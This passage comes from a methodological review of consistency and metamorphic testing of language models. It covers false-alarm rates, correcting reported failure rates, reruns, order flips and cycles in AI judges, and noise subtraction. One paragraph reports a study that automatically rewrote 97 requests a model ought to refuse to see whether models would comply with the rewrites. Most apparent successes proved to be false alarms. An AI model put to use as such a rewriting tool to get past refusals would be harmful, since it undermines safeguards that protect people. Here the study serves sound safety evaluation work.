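On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The differences between relations were far larger:

| Rewrite | Expected result | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two things whose relation runs one way, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | A different answer | 39% |
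| Replace some characters at random | The same answer | 23% |
| Paraphrase | The same answer | 17% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | The same answer | 11% |
| Given that A implies B and B implies C, compare A with C | No contradiction | Under 1% |

The rule in the last row is easy to satisfy because it excludes only one of the three possible labels. An average over all 36 relations therefore depends heavily on which ones the tester picked, and more rules like this one would have made the same models look much more consistent.

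The models had probably seen the datasets in training. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered badly garbled questions suspiciously well, so memorised answers may have hidden some failures.

### What an answer key catches, and what it misses

All four datasets come with answer keys. LLMorph doesn't need them, but Cho and colleagues used them to see which errors each method finds. The key covers only the source input, so it can't mark the answer to the rewritten one. These are the approximate shares of all tests:

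| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding. The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the consistency test detected a problem in only about a quarter of those. A model that gets a question wrong will often get the paraphrase wrong in the same way.

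Conversely, 11% of tests produced a violation even though the source answer was right. If such a violation is real, the mistake must be in the answer to the rewritten input, so an answer key would miss it. Many violations were not real, so the 11% is best read as an upper limit on what the consistency tests added.

The key has problems too. For relation extraction, it marked 87% of the source answers as wrong. Much of this is probably because some texts support several correct answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", and a key that lists only one of these relations will count the other as wrong.

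### Reading the violations by hand

To find out how many violations were real, Cho and colleagues randomly picked up to three from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and relation, for a maximum of 972. The paper reports checking 937 in its introduction but 967 in its results. The three researchers divided the cases among themselves, so apparently only one person judged each case.

Cho and colleagues classed 62% of the reported failures they checked as real. The other 38% were false alarms, though the share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Cho and colleagues consider this comparable to earlier work on language software, and Terragni has since written that language models don't make the problem worse. But in 11 of the 15 earlier studies they list, even the highest false-alarm rate was below 38%, although those studies sampled their violations in different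 ways.

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause. One rewrite was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people could decipher. A rewrite can also change too little when the relation requires a different answer. If a program deletes a keyword that the question didn't depend on, the model is right to give the same answer.

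A second cause is a relation that doesn't strictly hold. The auditors put only one violation in their category for rules that make no sense for the given input, but that category seems too narrow. A model may rightly score a "superb" film higher than a "great" one, as in the earlier star-rating example, and an auditor can blame either the rewrite or the rule for the violation.

Under another rule, a review should get a stronger score when its nouns and adjectives are in capitals. This rule produced violations in 21% of tests, and Cho and colleagues recommend it because few of them were false alarms. But a model that ignores capital letters is arguably not making an error. If the auditors had judged the rules themselves more strictly, they would have counted fewer than 62% of the violations as real.

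The remaining large group of false alarms consists of good answers that the program wrongly judged different. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with a longer sentence that meant the same thing. In relation extraction, 24% came from pairs of answers that were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. Inference had no such cases because its labels can be compared exactly. Fixed labels can still cause errors if the program can't find them in the model's output. *LGMT* (2026), a study of logical reasoning tests, counts these reading errors separately from rewrites that changed the meaning.

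### Correcting the reported rate

The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of audited violations that were real, which gives 18% × 0.62, or about 11%. But the audited violations were not a fair sample of all violations, because the researchers took three from every combination, whether it had produced five violations or thousands. This sampling is useful for learning about every rule, but it gives rare violations too much weight in the average.

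Suppose a tester runs two rules 1,000 times each. The first produces 400 violations, of which 40% are real, and the second produces 40, of which 90% are real. An audit of equal numbers from each would find that 65% are real on average. The reported rate over both rules is 22%, so the corrected rate would be 14.3%. In fact there are 160 + 36 = 196 real failures in 2,000 tests, which is 9.8%. The tester should therefore correct each rule separately and then add up:

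corrected rate = sum of (violations × share real) for every rule / total number of tests

This still leaves out real failures among the tests that passed, which can occur, for instance, when two different answers get too high a similarity score. To include them, somebody has to audit a sample of passes too. If 3% of the passes in the LLMorph experiment were real failures, and the 62% figure was representative, the corrected rate would be 0.18 × 0.62 + 0.82 × 0.03, or 13.6%.

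Now suppose the tester runs the same suite on a newer model and gets a reported rate of 12%. Multiplying by 0.62 again would be a mistake, because false alarms don't become rarer just because real failures do. What might stay the same is how the test treats each kind of case. In the example, the test catches 82% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 92% of the cases without one (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction for this situation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978:

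real rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the newer model, the real rate is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.74, or about 5.4%. The reported rate fell by a third, but the real rate fell by about 60%.

With a specificity of 92%, a perfect model would still have a reported failure rate of 8%, and the formula gives a negative estimate for any reported rate below that. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, which happens when the automatic check is bad at telling real failures from false ones.

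It also assumes that the check makes the same errors on the new model as on the audited one, which is doubtful for rewritten questions. When a faulty rewrite changes a question's meaning, a weak model may miss the change, repeat its answer and pass, while a stronger model may notice it, correctly change its answer and have that counted as a violation.

In an example from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer gave a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. A correction based on an audit of 288 other cases reduced this to 3.2 points, while a model that rated all the target cases directly gave 7.0. A larger audit would have made the corrected figure more precise, but not more accurate unless the audited cases resembled the target cases.

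### Running the failures again

Because reading violations is slow, one shortcut is to rerun them and trust those that recur. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups (a group is a source input with its follow-up) nine times, making ten runs with the original. Of these groups, 62% failed in at least six runs and 28% failed in all ten.

Of the violations they had classed as real in their audit, 21% recurred all ten times, compared with 23% of the false alarms. A violation that recurred every time was therefore no more likely to be real than one that didn't.

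The average for false alarms combines two different groups. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewrites, 46% failed all ten times, more than twice the rate for real failures. The reruns used the same faulty rewrite, and a model that answers the altered question sensibly will usually give the same answer again. Of those caused by errors in comparing answers, only 0% to 11% failed every time, depending on the type of error. The model might answer "unknown" on one run and with a full sentence on the next, and the alarm disappears whenever the two wordings being compared happen to match. A tester who kept only the violations that recur every time would remove most comparison errors but keep many of the faulty rewrites.

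These figures also confirm that the audited sample wasn't typical. In the sample, 21% of real failures and 23% of false alarms recurred every time, so the overall figure should lie between the two, but it was 28%. Chance is an unlikely explanation with over 900 audited cases. The audit underweighted the most failure-prone rules, and the violations from those rules must have been more repeatable than the rest.

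Rerunning only the failures makes them look more repeatable than they are. The ten runs include the original one, which failed by definition, so every group has at least one failure in ten. On average, groups failed about 61% of the nine new runs.

The larger problem is that nobody reran the tests that passed. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 tests fail every time and the other 900 fail 10% of the time. The first run produces about 190 failures. If the tester reruns only those, 100 fail every time and about 90 rarely fail again, so most failures look repeatable and only about 90 tests look unstable, when 900 are. The tester never reran the other 810 or so unstable tests because they passed the first time.

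Cho and colleagues concluded that randomness is not a major concern. Their reruns support this for many of the violations they had found, but the reruns can't show how many of the roughly 450,000 passing groups would have failed on another run. Rerunning all of those groups would have cost too much, but a random sample of a few thousand would have been enough to estimate the number.

### Faulty rewrites collect among the failures

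Newer models write better paraphrases than Hermes 2, but even a few faulty paraphrases can cause many of the reported failures, as in the earlier search example. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They automatically generated 1,836 rewrites of 97 requests that a model ought to refuse, then looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused the original but complied with the rewrite. Three automatic judges, voting by majority, found 312 such cases.

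Three people then checked all 312 apparent failures and confirmed only 19, or 6%. In a random sample of all the rewrites, 89% had kept the intent of the original request, but only 28% of the rewrites behind the apparent failures clearly had. The program wrote the requests without using the models' answers, so faulty rewrites can collect among the failures even when nobody is searching for violations. Many of the other false alarms were answers that the judges had counted as compliance but people had not.

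In about 80% of the reruns of these 312 rewrites, the judges again labelled the answer as compliance. The apparent failures were even more repeatable than those in the LLMorph experiment, but far fewer were real.

Automatic filters can remove many bad rewrites before people read them. An early example is *AEON* (2022), which looks for rewrites that change the correct label or sound unnatural. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested a newer filter on small models trained for a single task. In this filter, one language model checks whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other, and another checks whether the rewrite reads naturally. In one experiment, they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, and filtering reduced the apparent failure rate from 17.57% to 1.71%.

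The meaning check also discards many valid tests, so not all of that drop consists of false alarms. Human raters agreed that 94.7% of the rewrites it accepted had kept the correct label, but they said the same of 66 of the 108 it rejected.

Some bad rewrites may still get through, because the meaning check requires a score of only 0.08 out of 1. Chen and Besenk list "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" as a rewrite, where the words "albeit terrible" were not in the original sentence. It scores 0.65 and passes both checks, though most readers would say the opinion has changed. They chose the threshold partly by looking at how many failures would remain, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results.

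Rewrites are easier to check in mathematics. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a model write variants of 100 school maths problems. Most types of variant had to keep the original numbers and answer, and the test set included only the 4,473 variants that passed automatic checks. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a model edited single steps of mathematical arguments to make them invalid. A panel of models judged that 97.8% of 12,784 edits had worked, and removing the rest changed no model's main score by more than 0.01. When the panel and a human disagreed, the panel was usually stricter.

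When a model also proposes the rules, they need checking too. Zheng and colleagues expect this checking to become the new bottleneck, since models can now produce plausible but invalid rules faster than experts can review them. *SANE* (2026), a program that generates tests for AI judges, therefore has a panel assess each rule and then a sample of the cases built from it. One of its rules is that adding an insult without swear words should never lower a text's toxicity score. The rule is sound, but a case built from it is useful only if the added sentence is insulting.

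## AI judges: order swaps and circular preferences

An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and reward good answers during training. Usually the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one. Few of these comparisons have an answer key, but the judge's choices should still be consistent in two ways. It should pick the same answer when the order of the two is swapped, and its preferences shouldn't run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

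### Swapping the two answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested both relations on 650 questions with six answers each. Six answers form 15 pairs, and the judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. Let y_ij be the verdict when answer i comes first: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Swapping the answers should only reverse the sign. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs where something else happens:

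IPI = (pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / (all pairs)

If three of the 15 pairs flip in this sense, the IPI is 0.2. A win that turns into a tie counts as much as a complete reversal.

Total order violation (TOV) covers all 30 verdicts on a question at once. It is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the rest to fit a single ranking, in which answers may share a place:

TOV = minimum over all rankings of (verdicts that disagree with the ranking)

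Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, regardless of which answer in each pair is shown first. Reversing one of these preferences removes the cycle, but each preference consists of two verdicts, one for each order, so the TOV is 2.

The questions come from a benchmark for judges and from logs of real chatbot conversations. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so those are much closer in quality. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges, all now at least a year old. The table shows four of them and a group of human annotators.

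| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Humans | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between people and aren't a fair baseline for a single judge.

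Some flips come from sampling noise rather than the order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this noise by repeating one unchanged comparison N times and calculating 1 − (count of the most common verdict)/N. Ten runs with seven votes for A, two for B and one tie give 0.3. Noise explains little in the tests by Feng and colleagues. When they repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each, at most about 3% of verdicts differed from the most common one. With two verdicts per pair, noise could flip about 6% of pairs, far fewer than even the best judge flipped on the hard set. A small Qwen model's IPI on that set also stayed at about 0.38 when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

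Order matters most when the judge has no strong preference. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, changed its choice after a swap on 11% of the pairs where it had given that choice a probability between 50% and 70%, and on 1.4% of those between 70% and 85%. Above 95%, it changed its choice on none of the 12,103 pairs.

Asking in both orders also lets the tester separate the judge's preference from the effect of position. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this by assuming position adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the preference for A without the position effect, and corresponds to picking A 62% of the time. Half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of coming first, which would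 lead this judge to pick the first of two equally good answers 71% of the time.

### What total order violation mostly counts

Most of TOV is order flips counted again, not circular preferences. No ranking can fit both verdicts on a pair that flipped, so every flipped pair adds at least 1 to TOV. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat flipped 0.436 × 15 = 6.54 pairs per question, which accounts for all but 0.16 of its TOV of 6.70. A contradiction among the pairs that didn't flip would add at least 2, so at most 0.16 / 2 = 8% of the hard questions can contain one for GPT-5-Chat. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is about 16%.

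Qwen3-235B and the humans flipped nearly the same number of hard pairs, but the humans' TOV was higher, at 6.52 compared with Qwen's 5.18. This could be because people with different tastes judged different pairs of the same answers.

### Contradictions in groups, and scores that disagree with comparisons

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, look for contradictions in groups of k answers. Their measure is the non-transitivity ratio:

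NTR_k = (groups of k answers with at least one contradiction) / (all groups of k answers)

A judge's verdicts contradict each other if x beats y and y beats z, but x doesn't beat z. They also contradict each other if x ties with y and y ties with z, but x doesn't tie with z.

The ratio depends heavily on k. Suppose five answers contain a single contradictory triple. Then NTR_3 is 10%, because one of the ten triples is contradictory. NTR_4 is 40%, because two of the five groups of four include that triple, and NTR_5 is 100%, because the only group of five includes it.

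Wang and colleagues also have the same judge score each answer alone from 1 to 5 and then compare the answers directly. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs where the scores and the comparison disagree. This happens, for example, when two answers both score 4 but the judge picks a winner, or when they score 4 and 3 but the judge calls a tie.

The paper used 580 questions from two standard chatbot benchmarks. The conflict ratio is based on 10,800 pairs, and the results for each group size are based on more than 40,000 comparisons. Each cell shows the result for the usual method, then for the paper's own method.

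| Judge | Conflict ratio | NTR_4 | NTR_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The usual method has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Most of the contradictions involved ties, so verdicts that changed with the order probably caused many of them. TrustJudge instead adds up the judge's probabilities for each answer over both orders and picks the answer with the higher total. Suppose a judge gives A 90% when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. The usual method records a tie, while TrustJudge picks A, which totals 1.35 to B's 0.65.

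It treats scores in a similar way. In one example from the paper, the judge gave about 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The usual method would record the more likely score, 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.38. Using the average can separate two answers that would otherwise both get a 3.

Some of the improvement in NTR follows automatically from having fewer ties. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. That measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the humans preferred one answer, so even breaking ties at random could have raised it.

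### What coin flips would produce

Three pairs have eight possible combinations of winners, and two of these are circles. A judge that flips a coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples. The chance level rises with the size of the group, and it rises again if the tester asks in both orders and records disagreements as ties:

| Answers in the group | One verdict per pair | Both orders, disagreements recorded as ties |
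|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 63% | 94% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.7% |

Both columns describe the same judge, which decides by coin flip. The second column is the right comparison for the usual method in *TrustJudge*. By that measure, even Llama 3.2 3B, with 32% for groups of four, was far from random.

Counting cycles can completely miss a strong position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If the tester always lists A before B, and both before C, the verdicts are that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, which is not a cycle. If the tester chooses the order at random for each pair, the same judge's verdicts are random and form cycles in 25% of triples on average.

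### Circular preferences and noisy ones

Now take a judge with a fixed order, A above B above C, that makes random mistakes. It picks the better answer 80% of the time for A and B, 80% for B and C, and 90% for A and C, which are furthest apart. A cycle can arise in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036

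That makes 10% of runs, although this judge's preferences aren't circular. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices aren't irrational in themselves. The tester needs a rule for when a set of choices counts as a preference.

One answer is to apply the relation to choice probabilities instead of single verdicts. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the judge picks A over B, and suppose P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2. The economics paper *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three versions of transitivity for this case:

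- Weak: P(A, C) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate: P(A, C) is at least the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C).
- Strong: P(A, C) is at least the larger of the two.

The noisy judge satisfies all three versions. If it picked A over C only 20% of the time, it would violate even the weak version. Its preferences would then be truly circular, and 52% of runs (0.8³ + 0.2³) would produce a cycle.

To test for a circular preference, the tester asks the judge to compare each pair many times, half in each order, and then checks the pair with the weakest preference. Suppose that in 50 runs per pair, A beats B 40 times, B beats C 38 times and C beats A 33 times. The weakest preference is for C over A. A judge with no preference between the two would have only a 1.6% chance of picking C at least 33 times, so the circle is probably real. If C had won 28 times, the corresponding chance would be 24%, and the judge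 could easily be indifferent or slightly prefer A. Anyone who checks many triples needs a stricter cutoff, because some will look circular by chance.

A likelihood-ratio test formalises this by comparing how well the data fit the best set of probabilities with how well they fit the best set without a circle. In the example, the best circle-free set changes only the third link, moving it to 50%, which makes the data about 13.5 times less likely. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the theory behind existing tests assumes that no pair is at exactly 50%. That assumption is awkward for judges, which often compare answers of nearly equal quality.

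The cycle rate gives a rougher check. If a judge satisfies the moderate version and its mistakes are independent, no triple can have a cycle rate above 25%. A higher rate therefore needs an explanation other than noise around one ranking. A lower rate doesn't rule out circular preferences, since a weakly circular judge can stay close to 25% and an average over many triples can hide a few circular ones.

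Like the flip rate, a simple count of violations treats small violations the same as large ones. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, it violates the weak version of transitivity whether it picks A over C 49% of the time or never. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds a graded measure for this reason.

When Jev compared every pair of 80 responses, only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were circular. Weak transitivity held in 98.4% of the triples checked and strong transitivity in 80.2%, so Jev was more consistent in choosing the better response than in rating how much better it was.

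*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether intransitivity in other models' choices could be explained by random variation around a single underlying score for each option. Random variation could not explain it for any combination of model and dataset. One combination was gpt-oss-20b with the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

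A model could produce this pattern by switching between rankings. Suppose a judge ranks three answers by accuracy in a third of runs (A, B, C), by clarity in another third (B, C, A), and by brevity in the rest (C, A, B). None of these rankings is circular, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A in two thirds of runs each.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When they had a judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, its IPI fell by 16.1% and its TOV by 11.0%. This supports their suspicion, but most of the inconsistency remained.

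### Documents with many cycles

A judge with a low average cycle rate can still fail badly on a few documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 news articles. The judges compared the summaries in pairs on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with three runs per pair and no ties allowed. The average cycle rate for a judge on one criterion ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

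That contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B had that rate on coherence, and 33% of its articles had a cycle. Mistral Small had a rate of 4.1%, which would affect about 90% of articles if cycles fell at random, but only 50% had one. Some clustering is inevitable, since one wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles.

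The worst article is better evidence that averages mislead. When Mistral Small compared eight summaries of it for coherence, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20. The verdicts were therefore as inconsistent as coin flips, perhaps because the summaries were about equally coherent.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible until no cycles remained. Compared with counting wins, this brought one judge's ranking closer to the human one, moved another's further away and made no difference for the other two. They conclude that cycles are more useful for finding articles that a person should check than for repairing rankings.

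### Cycle rates and judge reliability

If judges with many cycles are worse judges, a tester could give them less weight without needing any human labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tried this with eight small open models. They assumed that judge k prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

where s_i and s_j are the quality of the answers and σ_k describes how noisy the judge is. A computer fits all these numbers to the judges' comparisons alone. A judge's estimated reliability is 1/σ_k.

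Judges that were more reliable by this measure tended to produce fewer cycles, with correlations of 0.90 on a set of summaries and 0.93 on a set of chatbot replies. That is not surprising, because both numbers measure how well the same comparisons fit one ranking. More informatively, reliable judges also tended to agree more with human ratings, but these correlations were lower, at 0.72 and 0.67, and are imprecise because there were only eight judges. Weighting judges by reliability raised the combined ranking's correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505 on the summaries. Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method will preserve it.

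Their cycle rates probably include order effects as well. On one criterion for the chatbot replies, the average rate was 0.44, which is higher than possible if every pair has one winner. Each conversation had six replies, which form 20 triples, and with one winner per pair at most 8 of those triples can be circles, a rate of 0.40. The formula counts a circle in each direction, so the rate can exceed this limit if the judge picks the first reply in both orders.

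A cycle rate also depends on how similar the answers are, so comparisons between judges are fair only when they use the same answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an extreme example with another label-free statistic. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, because it depended largely on how the set of answers was put together.

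*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that having judges write out their reasoning before comparing answers made them more accurate but also more intransitive. When Feng and colleagues removed written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's IPI on the hard set fell from 0.467 to 0.349, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 0.413 to 0.649.

### Ties and forced choices

Forcing a judge to choose turns real ties into apparent preferences. If three answers are equally good, a judge that can declare ties, and does so, produces no contradictions, but one that must name a winner and picks at random produces cycles in 25% of triples. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that different shares of ties can produce the same pattern of forced choices, so the number of ties can't be worked out from those choices alone.

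When ties are allowed, a judge that applies one consistent scale can still appear to contradict itself. Suppose three answers have a quality of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 0.5. It rates the first two as equal and the last two as equal, but prefers the third to the first. Both NTR and TOV count this as a contradiction. Broken ties are therefore weaker evidence of error than strict cycles, and a tester should count them separately.

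A judge may give two answers the same score but still prefer one of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though it could have declared a tie.

Counting conflicting verdicts as ties can be even more misleading. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a Qwen model to compare each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. At temperature zero, its votes split evenly on 929 pairs, which looked like ties, but on 905 of them the model had picked whichever answer was shown first all four times.

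## How much inconsistency random output produces by itself

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 90% of runs, and to a paraphrase of it in 90% of runs. The rewording doesn't change how often it answers "yes", so there is no real inconsistency to detect. But a tester who runs each wording once will still get one "yes" and one "no" in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, entirely because of sampling noise.

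### Subtracting the noise from yes-or-no answers

To measure the noise, the tester runs each wording more than once and compares answers to the same wording. Let p be the chance of a "yes" under the first wording and q the chance under the second. The chances that two runs disagree are

- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq for one run of each wording
- 2p(1 − p) for two runs of the first wording
- 2q(1 − q) for two runs of the second wording.

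The average disagreement within a wording is therefore p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the disagreement between wordings gives

(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The result is zero whenever p and q are equal, however random the model's answers are. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, single runs of the two wordings disagree 42% of the time. Two runs of the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, or 33% on average. The difference is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, which is (0.9 − 0.6)².

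Each wording needs at least two runs, because a single "yes" to one wording and a single "no" to the other could come from a model that always answers that way or from one that answers both at random.

With two runs per wording, the estimate for any one pair is rough and can be negative. If each wording produces one "yes" and one "no", the answers disagree in half of the comparisons between wordings and in all of those within a wording, so the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The tester should keep negative values when averaging over many pairs, because they offset the pairs whose answers differ by chance. A model that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability would score 0 on average, but 0.125 if the tester replaced negative values with zero.

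Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured both kinds of disagreement. They had four models answer each question five times in each of seven equivalent wordings, at a temperature of 0.7, and marked every answer right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. By the formula, the average (p − q)² is 0.106. The model's chance of a right answer therefore typically differed by about 33 percentage points (the square root of 0.106) between two wordings of the same question.

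In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, answers disagreed more between different wordings of a question than between repeated runs of the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could hardly vary.

The same subtraction works for free text if the tester can measure how far apart two answers are. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers to two different prompts, minus the average distance between answers to the first prompt and the average distance between answers to the second. For yes-or-no answers, this is 2(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" for the two prompts.

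The published code includes each answer's distance to itself, which is always zero, when it averages distances within a prompt. With the default of 40 answers per prompt, this understates the noise by only 2.5%. With two answers, it would understate the noise by half, and the model that says "yes" 90% of the time to both wordings would score 0.18 instead of 0.

A tester may also want to know whether a difference could be due to chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that reports the size of the shift between two sets of answers and a p-value. The size is usually more useful, because with enough runs almost any change to a prompt will produce a statistically significant shift.

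### Why noisy forecasts always look inconsistent

The gap between two probabilities is never negative, so noise doesn't cancel out when the tester averages gaps over many tuples. Suppose the forecasts for a claim and its denial each have noise of 0.05, as in the earlier search example. Even if the model has no underlying inconsistency, the sum of the two forecasts varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.071. If the noise is normally distributed, the average gap is 0.056, and 16% of pairs have a gap of more than 0.1.

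The bias is largest for the most consistent models. If another model is equally noisy but has a real gap of 0.1 on every pair, its average measured gap is 0.105, so noise adds only 0.005. This average is less than twice that of the first model, which is perfectly consistent apart from noise.

Squared gaps are easier to correct, because independent noise adds its variance to the expected squared gap whatever the real gap is. The two models have expected squared gaps of 0.005 and 0.015. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.005 leaves 0 and 0.01, whose square roots are the real gaps, 0 and 0.1.

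In practice the tester estimates the variance from the runs. If ā and d̄ are the average forecasts for the claim and the denial over n runs each, and s_a² and s_d² are the sample variances of those runs, then

corrected squared gap = (ā + d̄ − 1)² − s_a²/n − s_d²/n

Suppose a model gives a claim probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36 in two runs, and gives its denial 0.78 and 0.74 in two others. The averages sum to 1.09, which is 0.09 above 1, so the squared gap is 0.0081. The sample variances are 0.0018 and 0.0008. Dividing each by two, the number of runs, and adding the results gives 0.0013. Subtracting this from the squared gap leaves 0.0068, or a corrected gap of 0.082. For a whole test suite, the tester should average the corrected squares before taking the square root, since some of them will be negative.

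The formula for yes-or-no answers is a special case of this one. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the squared gap between two answers is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree.

The arbitrage score by Paleka and colleagues has the same upward bias. When the forecasts for two paraphrases are near 50%, the score is close to the square of the gap between them, so noise of 0.05 in each forecast produces an average score of about 0.005, half their threshold for a violation.

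### Rerunning the unchanged prompt

These formulas don't correct a violation rate, which depends on how many tuples fall on each side of a threshold. The tester can instead measure a rerun baseline by repeating the whole test without changing the wording and counting the "violations".

The baseline has to use the same number of answers per tuple as the real test. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap between two runs is 0.056, but the average gap between the highest and lowest of four runs is 0.103. Comparing four paraphrases with two reruns would therefore make paraphrasing seem to reduce consistency even if it had no effect.

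Fluri and colleagues measured a baseline for forecasts in 2023. In 2026, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues measured one for models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction (*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*), and Jack, Lehman and colleagues measured one for AI assistants that recommend products (*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*).

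| Study | Measure | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | Questions whose four forecasts span more than 0.2 | 6% | 31% |
| Jeung and colleagues | Standard deviation of scores from 1 to 5 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Jack and colleagues | Overlap of recommended brands (1 = identical) | 0.50–0.61 | 0.29 |

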